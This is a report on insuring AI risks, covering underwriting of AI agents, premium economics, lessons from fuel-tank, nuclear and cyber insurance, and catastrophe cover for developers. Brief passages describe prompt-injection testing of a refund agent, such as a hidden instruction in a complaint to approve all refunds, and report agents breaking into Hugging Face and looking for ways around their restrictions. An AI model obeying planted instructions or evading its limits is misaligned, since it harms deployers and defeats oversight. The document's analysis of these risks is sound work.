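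A more careful underwriter, the person who decides whether to insure an applicant and at what price, also asks about the AI. Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, insurance adviser Panos Leledakis says his peers are considering whether the applicant has an AI policy, how it controls data and access, and whether it trains staff about misuse. He could not confirm that the answers were yet decisive. The refund company could answer all these questions well even if its agent gave refunds to anyone who asked.

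A specialist therefore tests the agent. Armilla says it examines a system's architecture, training data, setting and operational controls, along with trends in lawsuits and regulation. AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks. For the refund agent, a tester might claim to have returned goods that never existed, or hide an instruction in a complaint telling the agent to approve everything.

If the agent wrongly refunds the tester in 4% of attempts, the underwriter can decline the application, exclude refunds from the cover, or require changes before the policy starts. It might require that a person approve refunds above $500 and that the company log every action the agent takes. If the company later switches off the approval step, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim.

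The insurer then sets a price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes starting from the expected loss, meaning roughly how often the agent will fail and how much each failure will cost. The underwriter would estimate this from test results and data on how heavily customers use the agent, then adjust it for the agent's design, its safeguards and the industry it serves. Finally, the underwriter would add a charge for the chance that many policyholders suffer the same failure at once.

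Two companies with equal revenue could then pay very different premiums, and insurers need that flexibility to reward safeguards. But pricing this way is mostly a plan. Proeve has seen no public demonstration that a test score predicts how often an AI system will cause losses or how large they will be. The score also depends on which tricks the tester chooses, so if one tester reports a 4% failure rate, another might reasonably report 1% or 15%.

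The cost of testing is a further obstacle. If the yearly premium is $30,000, an insurer can't spend $20,000 on testing and expect a profit. Small applicants will probably keep getting questionnaires instead of tests unless a shared certificate spreads the expense.

During the policy term, the insurer could repeat the tests or watch usage data supplied by the model's developer. Both sides have reasons to resist this monitoring. Policyholders fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute over a claim. Insurers fear being sued if they find a weakness and fail to act on it. Proeve recalls this "Better not to know" attitude from his time at a cyber insurance firm.

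At renewal a year later, the agent may be running on a different model and doing much more. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of task that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold in a year, and a premium based on last year's test results would reflect the risks of a much less capable agent.

The same publication also advises insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of upstream model developers, because three developers supply more than 80% of deployments and one defect could produce thousands of claims. The exclusion is prudent for insurers, but it makes insurance less likely to improve the models themselves. If the refund company's policy excludes faults in the rented model, its insurer has much less reason to ask how the developer trained or tested it.

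### What a lower premium is worth

Premiums for technology E&O cover vary widely. A rough working assumption, not drawn from a survey, is 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit. Trout's own rough estimate assumed 2% to 3% across all American property and casualty insurance. With premiums at 0.3% to 3% of a $10 million limit, a hypothetical 20% discount for having a safeguard would save $6,000 to $60,000.

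| Premium as a share of the limit | Yearly premium | Saving from a 20% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 3% | $300,000 | $60,000 |

The saving is D in the earlier decision rule, the yearly insurance benefit from adopting a practice. It could pay for keeping better logs or for an approval step on large refunds, but not for the $2 million safeguard in the earlier example. That developer needed a benefit of more than $800,000 when the chance of losing a sale was 0.1, and even a free policy would save at most $300,000.

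At the top rate, a 20% discount is worth 0.6% of the limit. A developer would need more than $333 million of cover for the discount to repay $2 million a year. That is over six times the largest limit in the specialist market, and slightly more than the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly holds. Discounts of this size can encourage inexpensive safety practices, but they won't pay for a large safety programme.

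A refusal to insure can matter far more. If the refund company makes $5 million of sales to shops that insist on insurance, at a 60% margin, losing its cover puts $3 million of profit at risk. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that smaller AI vendors already need insurance to win large contracts, and safeguards to get insured. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout was consulting for it, so they are describing a market that AIUC hopes to serve.

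Their argument currently has a gap, because a company that dislikes AIUC's conditions can buy a policy from an ordinary insurer that never tests the agent, and show its customers that policy instead. If exclusions became common in E&O policies, companies would lose that option, and the sellers of affirmative cover would have much more influence over how companies build their products.

### What the loss data show, and whom plaintiffs sue

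Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims, but AI has few of them, and their sizes vary enormously. CSIS lists Air Canada's C$812 chatbot case, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An average of these figures would be almost useless to an underwriter because the events are hardly comparable. Arup was the victim of a crime rather than a company that harmed someone with its AI, and the Google figure is only what the plaintiff asked for.

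Counts of lawsuits vary too. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, which found that deployers "barely register". Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Wolfe Research, an investment research firm, estimated that American businesses faced about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits in 2025 alone. The totals presumably differ because the researchers counted different things, so none is a dependable basis for setting a premium.

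New generative AI lawsuits rose by 59% in one year and 137% in the next, according to Risk & Insurance. CSIS traces the 137% figure to Testudo, which sells insurance against such suits, but independent evidence also points to growth. *Visible to the Court* (2026) found that the number of American federal court opinions involving AI had more than doubled since 2023.

Copyright cases help explain why developers stand out in the 2026 study. These cases usually concern the data a developer used for training, so a bank or law firm that only uses the model is a less obvious target. Deepfake incidents are common but often not worth suing over, because the person responsible may be anonymous or have no money.

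Deployers may still suffer more losses than the lawsuit counts suggest. *Visible to the Court* found a mismatch between the AI harms that people record and the ones that reach court opinions, and cases that settle early may never produce an opinion. The insurer Allianz says AI losses are often recorded under other headings, such as cyber or product liability, because most insurers have no system for tracking them. Michael Daum, who runs its AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg." Allianz profits from selling cover, but its point about how losses are recorded is plausible. For example, underwriters who insure lawyers already report rising AI-related losses (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

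An insurer that followed past claims would reward a developer for licensing its training data long before it rewarded tests for dangerous capabilities. In the data that Risk & Insurance cites, patent claims made up 11.9% of cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy and misuse of personal data 10.2%. Chatbot safety is a partial exception, because lawsuits give insurers a good reason to ask how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. In one such suit, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI.

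### Whether buyers' contracts require AI cover

Trout's paper calls general liability and cyber policies "practically a prerequisite" for selling to large customers. But there is little evidence that many contracts now require insurance that explicitly covers AI, and even AIUC's founders don't cite a specific contract that does.

Buyers have good reason to start asking, because developers' contracts leave buyers with most of the risk. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A retailer that had paid OpenAI $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million because of a faulty answer could recover at most $200,000 from it. Several large developers promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims of injury, discrimination or fraud.

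Terms like these also weaken an insurer's influence over the developer. If its contracts pass most of the loss to customers, the developer has less to insure, so a premium discount is worth less to it. The customers' insurers bear more of the loss, but they rarely deal with the developer.

An insurance requirement that doesn't mention AI may not protect the buyer against losses caused by AI. Certificates of insurance usually list the types of policy and their limits but often omit the exclusions, so a supplier could meet a contract's requirement for $5 million of general liability cover with a policy that contains the AI exclusion CG 40 47. To guard against this, the buyer would have to ask for the policy wording or require in the contract that the cover include losses caused by AI.

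## Whether insurance has made policyholders more careful

Insurance has made some policyholders more careful, but the best evidence comes from risks quite unlike AI. Owners of underground fuel tanks in Michigan had fewer leaks after the state made them buy private insurance priced by risk. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect the plants they cover, and the insurers' ratings of those plants correlate with other measures of safety. Cyber insurance, the type most similar to AI insurance, has a weaker record, and legal scholars disagree about whether AI insurers will do better.

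### How cover can make a company more or less careful

An example with invented figures shows how either moral hazard or the insurer's loss prevention can win.

Suppose a chemical company has $10 million of assets and a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $100 million of damage. Better valves would cost $300,000 a year and cut the chance of an accident by half a percentage point. Daily checks would cost $20,000 a year and cut it by a quarter of a point. The valves would prevent $500,000 of expected damage a year and the checks $250,000, so both are worth having.

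| The company's insurance | What the valves save it each year | What the checks save it each year | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $25,000 | Checks only |
| Full cover at a flat premium | $0 | $0 | Neither |
| Full cover at a premium equal to the expected damage | $500,000 | $250,000 | Both |
| Full cover at a flat premium, but only for companies that have both | Its cover | Its cover | Both, if the cover is worth the $320,000 they cost |

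Insurance makes the company less careful than it would be uninsured if the premium is flat, but more careful if the premium depends on the company's risk. This increase in care is the net regulatory effect. It occurs because the uninsured company can lose only $10 million, while the insurer would have to pay the full $100 million and charges for that in advance.

The company wouldn't buy the risk-priced policy unless a customer or a law required it. The policy and both safeguards would cost $570,000 a year, while staying uninsured would cost about $95,000 in checks and expected losses.

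Making the safeguards a condition of cover has a big advantage over pricing by risk, because the insurer can do it without knowing the chance of an accident. It only needs to know that the safeguards are worth having and be able to check for them.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout, who works for the AI insurance company AIUC, argues that how much an insurer can improve safety depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the competition between insurers. Insurers can add little where a faulty product mainly hurts its buyers, because those buyers can already take their business elsewhere. They can add much more where rare disasters would hurt outsiders. Corporate buyers' questionnaires mostly leave out those harms, so insurers could in principle address them.

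### What insurers can do about a risk

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) describe insurers as private safety regulators. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they give the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police recover stolen cars. Insurers often take 20% off the premium for a car that has one. Owners can then decide whether the discount justifies the cost, whereas a law requiring LoJack in every car would also apply to owners for whom it made no sense.

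Insurers also use deductibles, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. Someone with a $5,000 deductible who suffers a $100,000 loss pays 5% of it. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two leading sceptics of regulation by insurance, regard a deductible as simply the absence of insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a large effect on behaviour.

Inspection is more direct. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste. Inspections are expensive, so insurers often accept the answers on an application and investigate them only after a claim. If an important answer is false, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This discourages lying and costs the insurer little, but it doesn't prevent wrong answers from applicants who misunderstand the question.

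Continuous monitoring can work well when technology makes it cheap. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30% safer.

An insurer can give a company an incentive to adopt a safeguard by refusing coverage until it does. That incentive disappears if insurers refuse coverage regardless of safeguards, and CSIS complains that American insurers are now "regulating by withdrawal" from AI.

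Insurers can also pay for research. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff list research and dealings with public regulators among seven ways liability insurers regulate.

### What the scholars disagree about

Ben-Shahar and Logue mainly compare insurers with government. They think insurers often have better information and stronger incentives, because an insurer that demands useless precautions loses customers and one that overlooks a danger loses money, while an official who makes either mistake may lose nothing. But they chose their examples to show insurance reducing risk, so their survey shows that regulation by insurance can work but not how often it does. They also accept that insurance sometimes increases risk.

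Abraham and Schwarcz argued in 2022 that claims about insurance making policyholders more careful were too optimistic. Sceptics, as Trout describes them, see insurers' safety work as only a "Band-Aid" for a problem that insurance created. Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that competition discourages prevention. If one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival can offer the factory a cheaper policy and take the benefit. They accept, however, that specialised insurers can be effective.

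Some clear failures of insurance support the sceptics. Those Trout cites include strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance and a study of insurance against discrimination claims. The study found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, rather than on how to run a healthy workplace.

Much of the disagreement comes from using different comparisons. A company whose premium follows its risk may be more careful than one with a flat premium but less careful than one with no insurance. Both camps could therefore accept the same study and draw opposite conclusions from it, as the research on fuel tanks shows.

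### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used a change in one state's law. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay to clean up a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to cover the cleanup costs. Such funds typically charged about $100 per tank a year, whether the tank was new or old and rusting.

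By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers based their premiums on risk. In 2004, Zurich's base premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 extra to buy and would save its owner more than $5,300 in today's money over 30 years. One leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. Another insurer refused to cover the oldest bare-steel systems.

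| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to close or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by an extra 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this amounted to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved around $400 million in clean-up costs.

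They also considered other explanations for Michigan's better results. Sites closed at about the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, so Michigan didn't do better merely by losing more petrol stations. Owners might have hidden more leaks because reporting one now raised their premiums, but failing to report cost $11,000 a day, and state rules required a check for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank.

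The size of the effect is uncertain. Michigan started with more leaks, so its leak rate might have fallen more than other states' even without the switch. If it would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the switch accounts for about 2,000 avoided leaks instead of 3,200, or about 1,600 using Indiana's percentage. Only one state switched, so something else specific to Michigan may also have contributed. Even so, insurance is the most likely cause, because the premiums rewarded investments that prevent leaks.

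Ben-Shahar and Logue use the study by Yin and colleagues to show that insurance can reduce moral hazard, which is true in a limited sense. The study compared private insurance with a state fund that charged everyone the same, not insured owners with uninsured ones. A sceptic could therefore say that Michigan had only removed a moral hazard that its own fund had created.

The case for insurance over other policies is stronger for small companies. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines give small firms too little incentive because they can escape by going bankrupt, and that firms also ignore safety rules. A private insurer can refuse to cover a bad tank. The state funds could in theory withhold money from owners who broke the rules, but an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told researchers that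 this did not necessarily happen, because owners and state legislators saw payment as an entitlement.

### Pollution and nuclear power

Research on China's pollution liability insurance is less encouraging. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Chen and colleagues (2022) as evidence that insurance can increase pollution overall, and Shi and colleagues (2023) as evidence of a weak improvement at best. Trout takes both studies to concern frequent, small-scale pollution. For rare and serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, Trout interprets the wider research as showing a net benefit from insurance.

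The contrast makes sense if everyday emissions rarely lead to a claim, because an insurer has no financial reason to reduce a harm it doesn't pay for. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that American environmental policies generally exclude gradual pollution, which the policyholder is more likely to know about. An AI insurer would have just as little reason to reduce harms spread so thinly that nobody sues. The Chinese results call for some caution, though, because dirtier companies may be more likely to buy insurance, and studies of this kind have to separate that from the effect of the insurance itself.

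Nuclear power has the most thorough inspections. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers only the nuclear industry, has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff. They regularly inspect plants and give each one an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Research cited by Trout found that the factor correlates with the government regulator's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's oversight body. This suggests that the ratings reflect how safe the plants are.

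Nuclear insurers also estimated the overall danger more accurately than the government did, according to a 1992 review of actual accidents. A 1981 analysis of their premiums implied that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government study at the time put it at once in 20,000 years.

It is harder to tell whether the inspections made the plants safer. Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, and gives insurers much of the credit. But the regulator and the industry body were also monitoring those plants. The correlation between their ratings may even mean that the insurers' inspectors mostly found problems others already knew about.

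### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers had much poorer information. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain that American state laws required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks. Victims usually kept quiet to protect their reputation and avoid lawsuits. Early cyber policies therefore covered mainly data breaches, the one kind of incident for which insurers had some figures.

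Insurers also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its safeguards. For example, a company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication for office email while leaving it off the accounts that control its backups. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Without it, an attacker who stole one administrator's password could delete the backups.

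Because insurers could not measure these differences well, they based most premiums on revenue and industry. Two retailers with the same sales might pay the same premium even if only one had invested heavily in security. More thorough assessments were possible, but brokers and clients disliked them, and an insurer that insisted on them risked losing the customer.

Ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, then surged. Schwarcz and Wolff say that the claims of 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led them to double or triple many premiums. Trout instead dates the unexpected losses to 2020 and 2021 and attributes them to the pandemic, which moved millions of people to poorly protected home working. The pandemic probably made the losses worse, but it can't explain a surge that began in 2019.

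Trout points out that cyber insurance has been profitable overall. Insurers measure this with the loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, and usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017, the cyber loss ratio was only 32.4%, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion. The ratio rose during the pandemic and later returned to its earlier level.

A healthy loss ratio doesn't mean that policyholders are safer. If an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $50 million in claims, its loss ratio is 50%. If attacks become twice as costly and the insurer doubles its premiums, the ratio is still 50%. Trout concedes that we can learn little from the figures about how accurately insurers price individual policyholders.

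Insurers have become more demanding since then. They now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. According to Trout, they also scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on a yearly form. This should catch some of what questionnaires miss, though an outside scan can't reveal everything about a company's internal controls.

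Some writers give insurers a lot of credit for these changes. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) argues that insurers' worries helped make multi-factor authentication standard. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says insurers reduce premiums for good safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff say they often don't. Neither article gives figures. Software companies and regulators were also promoting multi-factor authentication, so we can't tell from its spread how much insurers contributed.

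Some of what cyber insurers do may even increase the danger. After an attack, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may stop the investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, in case a court later treats them as evidence of negligence. The policyholder is then less likely to lose a lawsuit but also less likely to learn how the attackers got in. The practice also leaves insurers with poor records of which safeguards failed, so they don't know which ones to require.

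Insurers also pay ransoms, and Avraham and Porat warn in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that this money funds further attacks. They also argue that insurers profit from hacking because more attacks increase demand for cyber insurance. This gives insurers a questionable incentive but doesn't show that they act on it.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers did little to reduce policyholders' exposure to breaches, while Trout thinks insurers have recently improved. Both base their arguments on insurers' methods and finances rather than on a count of breaches prevented. Researchers could get closer to such a count by comparing policyholders with different renewal dates. If an insurer starts requiring multi-factor authentication in January, policyholders who renew that month must adopt it at once, while those who renew in December have until then. Comparing breaches in the two groups during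 those months would give a fairly good estimate of the requirement's effect.

### Whether AI insurers will repeat these failures

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same difficulties or worse. Many AI incidents don't have to be reported, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI system wrote the malicious code. Most insurers also lack staff who can audit an AI system. The experts they might hire agree on broad ideas such as audits and testing, but disagree about which specific safeguards work.

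Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers will therefore concentrate on reducing liability. Insurers might involve lawyers early and ask for safeguards that look good in court but don't make the systems safer. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough for insurers to study. For most other AI risks, they would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and safeguards. Trout also supports such reporting, since it would give insurers some of the data they lack and make damaging incidents harder to hide.

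But Trout thinks insurers can learn a lot about an AI system before it has caused any losses. Testers can attack a working AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear power station. Trout also expects fewer problems with opponents who adapt to each new defence, unless AI systems scheme against their own developers. That expectation looks less likely to hold since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Insurers may have to worry about both human attackers and agents that look for ways around their restrictions.

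Trout argues more convincingly that insurers don't need precise prices. An insurer could refuse to cover an AI vendor that lacks certain protections against prompt injection, much as cyber insurers now require multi-factor authentication.

This seems right, but multi-factor authentication suited the approach unusually well. It is cheap, insurers can check for it, and it makes a stolen password much less useful however the thief got it, so it keeps working when attackers change their methods.

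Some safeguards for AI agents have the same qualities. A rule that a refund agent can't pay out more than $500 without a person's approval holds whatever trick a customer tries and whichever model the agent runs on. A filter trained to recognise last year's prompt injections may be nearly useless in a few months, but an insurer could keep requiring it because it is easy to check.

Insurers also need enough bargaining power to insist on precautions. Trout notes that they have more when cover is scarce and expensive, and less when they are competing hard for customers. Cyber insurers' stricter demands fit that pattern, since they came after ransomware had pushed premiums up sharply. AI insurers may likewise have to wait for heavy losses before they can make such demands, especially while companies can still buy ordinary cover without a test.

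### What AI insurance has in common with the successes

| | Policyholders | Can the insurer see the safeguards? | How fast the risk changes | Who insures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | Tens of thousands of sites | Yes, from the tank's age and materials | Slowly | Commercial insurers with environmental policies |
| Nuclear plants | A few dozen sites | Yes, by inspection | Slowly | Specialised insurers |
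| Cyber | Very many companies | Partly | Fast | Mostly general insurers |
| Companies that use AI agents | Very many | Partly | Very fast | General insurers and a few specialists |
| Leading AI developers | A handful | Only with the developer's help | Very fast | Mostly general insurers |

Having few policyholders helps but isn't essential, as the fuel tanks show. Michigan alone had about 25,000 active sites in 1990. Insurers could set premiums without inspecting every site because they could estimate the chance of a leak fairly well from a few facts on a form, such as the tank's age and whether it had double walls.

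AI insurers have nothing as good yet. The nearest equivalents are simple limits on what an agent can do, such as spending caps, human approval and restricted access to data. Insurers can understand and check these limits, so insurance seems most likely to make deployers more careful here.

Like nuclear plants, leading AI developers are few enough that an insurer could afford to study each in depth. Whether it would do so depends partly on how much money it has at stake. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, and the specialist AI market offers nothing that large.

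A reactor changes little between inspections, but a developer may release several models in a year, so an inspector's report could be out of date before the policy expires, however large the policy is. Nuclear engineers also know far more about what makes a reactor fail than anyone knows about what makes a model misaligned, so an insurer could inspect a developer's security far more reliably than its alignment work.

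Competition may also discourage AI insurers from investing in loss prevention. Trout's paper cites research, including work on housing insurance in Switzerland, in which monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses. A monopolist keeps the benefit of what it learns. If an AI insurer paid for a large study of why agents fail, a rival could use the results to win over its safest customers, so the insurer has reason to spend on sales instead.

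## Who would insure a catastrophe caused by AI

Insurers would currently pay for only a small part of the damage from an AI catastrophe. Developers' policies are too small and exclude some of the worst kinds of disaster, and the richest developers can set money aside instead of buying insurance. Governments could require developers to buy large catastrophe policies, as the United States does with operators of nuclear power plants, but none appears to have done so.

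### Why ordinary policies stop short

Suppose an AI agent causes a week-long blackout across several states, and the victims sue the model's developer for $20 billion. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure, warlike acts, and nuclear or radiological harm. The first exclusion would apply to the blackout, and the second might too if a foreign military had used the agent.

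Even without the exclusions, the policies would be far too small. The largest specialist AI policies pay about $50 million, or 0.25% of the victims' claim. Many policies also have a smaller limit on the combined claims from one error. In an example from Trout, a technology company with a $5 million limit per claim suffers a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, and the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50 together.

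One faulty model could cause losses for many policyholders at once, which gives insurers a good reason to keep limits low. If an insurer sells 1,000 AI policies with a $10 million limit, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year, it can expect about ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will hardly ever see more than 20, so it could charge $150 million a year in premiums and usually make a profit. But if 600 of the policyholders use the same model and a defect hits them all, the insurer owes $6 billion, which is 40 years of premiums. Asianet Newsable reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers can't afford this kind of "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

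Some disasters would cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay. Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of cover, even across several policies, and that American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to owe. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. In the worst cases, there might be no working courts to award damages, or no survivors to claim them.

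### What OpenAI and Anthropic are reported to hold

OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. According to PYMNTS, one of the newspaper's sources said the true amount was "significantly lower", but all of them agreed that it would not be enough to cover the lawsuits OpenAI might lose. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The figure is more than a year old, so OpenAI may have bought more cover since.

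The press does not seem to have reported a comparable figure for Anthropic. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the company warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig (2026), *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company also said in the filing that a severe incident could be more than all insurers together have the money or expertise to cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

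Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is only weak evidence about the danger. Anthropic's copyright settlement is better evidence about its insurance. A judge approved the $1.5 billion deal in July (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of it. The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover, and it arose from an ordinary legal dispute in which nobody was physically hurt.

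Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse others for certain losses with no upper limit. Depending on what these promises cover, a disaster that began with one of Anthropic's customers could cost Anthropic far more than the customer had paid it.

### When the damage exceeds what a developer can pay

A judgment-proof developer, one that could not fully pay for the harms it might cause, has too little reason to prevent them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could raise $20 billion to pay victims and has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a disaster. Tighter control over what its AI agents can reach would cost $30 million a year and halve that chance.

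| Damage if the disaster happens | Average damage prevented each year | Developer's yearly saving, uninsured | With $2bn of cover | With $20bn of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| $50bn | $50m | $20m | $22m | $40m |
| $1tn | $1bn | $20m | $22m | $40m |

The last two columns assume that the premium falls in proportion to the risk. For a $50 billion disaster, containment is worth its $30 million cost for society, but an uninsured developer saves only $20 million because it can't lose more than it has. With $20 billion of cover, the saving rises to $40 million, so the developer pays for containment.

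The same cover has this effect when the damage is $1 trillion, even though it would pay for only 2% of the damage. But the developer would still reject a $100 million programme that prevented as much damage, because it could save at most $40 million.

In this example, $2 billion of cover makes almost no difference. A start-up with $50 million would respond much more strongly, because the cover would multiply the money at stake by 41.

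Judgment-proofness turned out to matter less than Trout had expected. The paper assesses which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, using company finances from mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were hard to judge, because their survival would depend on whether investors put in more money or pulled out. Both have grown a great deal since then, but Anthropic may not be much easier to judge now. It reported $16.3 billion of revenue and an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

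Trout also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because both are in a race that they believe will shape humanity's future. The main argument for insuring rich developers as well as poor ones is then that a premium turns the risk of a remote disaster into a bill the developer must pay this year, and that an insurer with enough at stake might pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund.

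### Insuring oneself through a captive

Large companies often insure some of their own risks through a captive insurer, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which invests the money and pays claims. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI has discussed setting one up with investors' money. By the time of the Financial Times report, OpenAI had raised roughly $60 billion, about 200 times its reported insurance cover.

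Captives have ordinary business advantages. They save the parent an outside insurer's profit margin, can cover risks that other insurers won't, and can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Naik (2026) reports in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* that companies building AI data centres are also using captives more, though for physical damage rather than liability.

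A developer that insures itself through a captive pays its own claims, so the insurance creates no moral hazard, and money set aside in the captive may still be there for victims if the rest of the company fails. But a captive adds no independent judgment. Its managers work for the parent's executives and are unlikely to stop them if they are overconfident or in a hurry to release a model. Trout expects a captive to accept more risk when its parent wants it to, even if its credit rating suffers, because it has no other customers to lose.

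Reinsurance could bring back some outside scrutiny. If OpenAI's captive insurer covered the first $500 million of any loss and wanted a reinsurer to cover the next $500 million, the reinsurer would have reason to ask how OpenAI contains its agents. But reinsurers' money is limited too, and a developer that dislikes their questions can keep the whole risk.

### Two designs for compulsory cover

A government could stop developers from opting out by making insurance compulsory. The effects would depend on the details, and Trout compares two designs.

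| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, including frequent small accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for infrastructure failure, or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
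| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with a strong credit rating, and no captives |
| Likely insurer | Competing general insurers, and captives for the largest developers | One specialised mutual or industry pool |

Under the broad design, insurers would compete for a new market and mostly wait to see what losses occurred. Companies would at least know more clearly what their policies covered. But insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives. Trout thinks the design would do little, if anything, for safety.

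The narrow design would require cover that the market doesn't sell. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at around 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $0.9 million to $9 million at typical prices for technology errors and omissions insurance. Ignoring expenses and profit, an insurer charging 6% to 10% would break even if it paid the full limit once every 10 to 17 years. Insurers probably expect disasters less often than that, and are charging extra because they don't know how likely one is.

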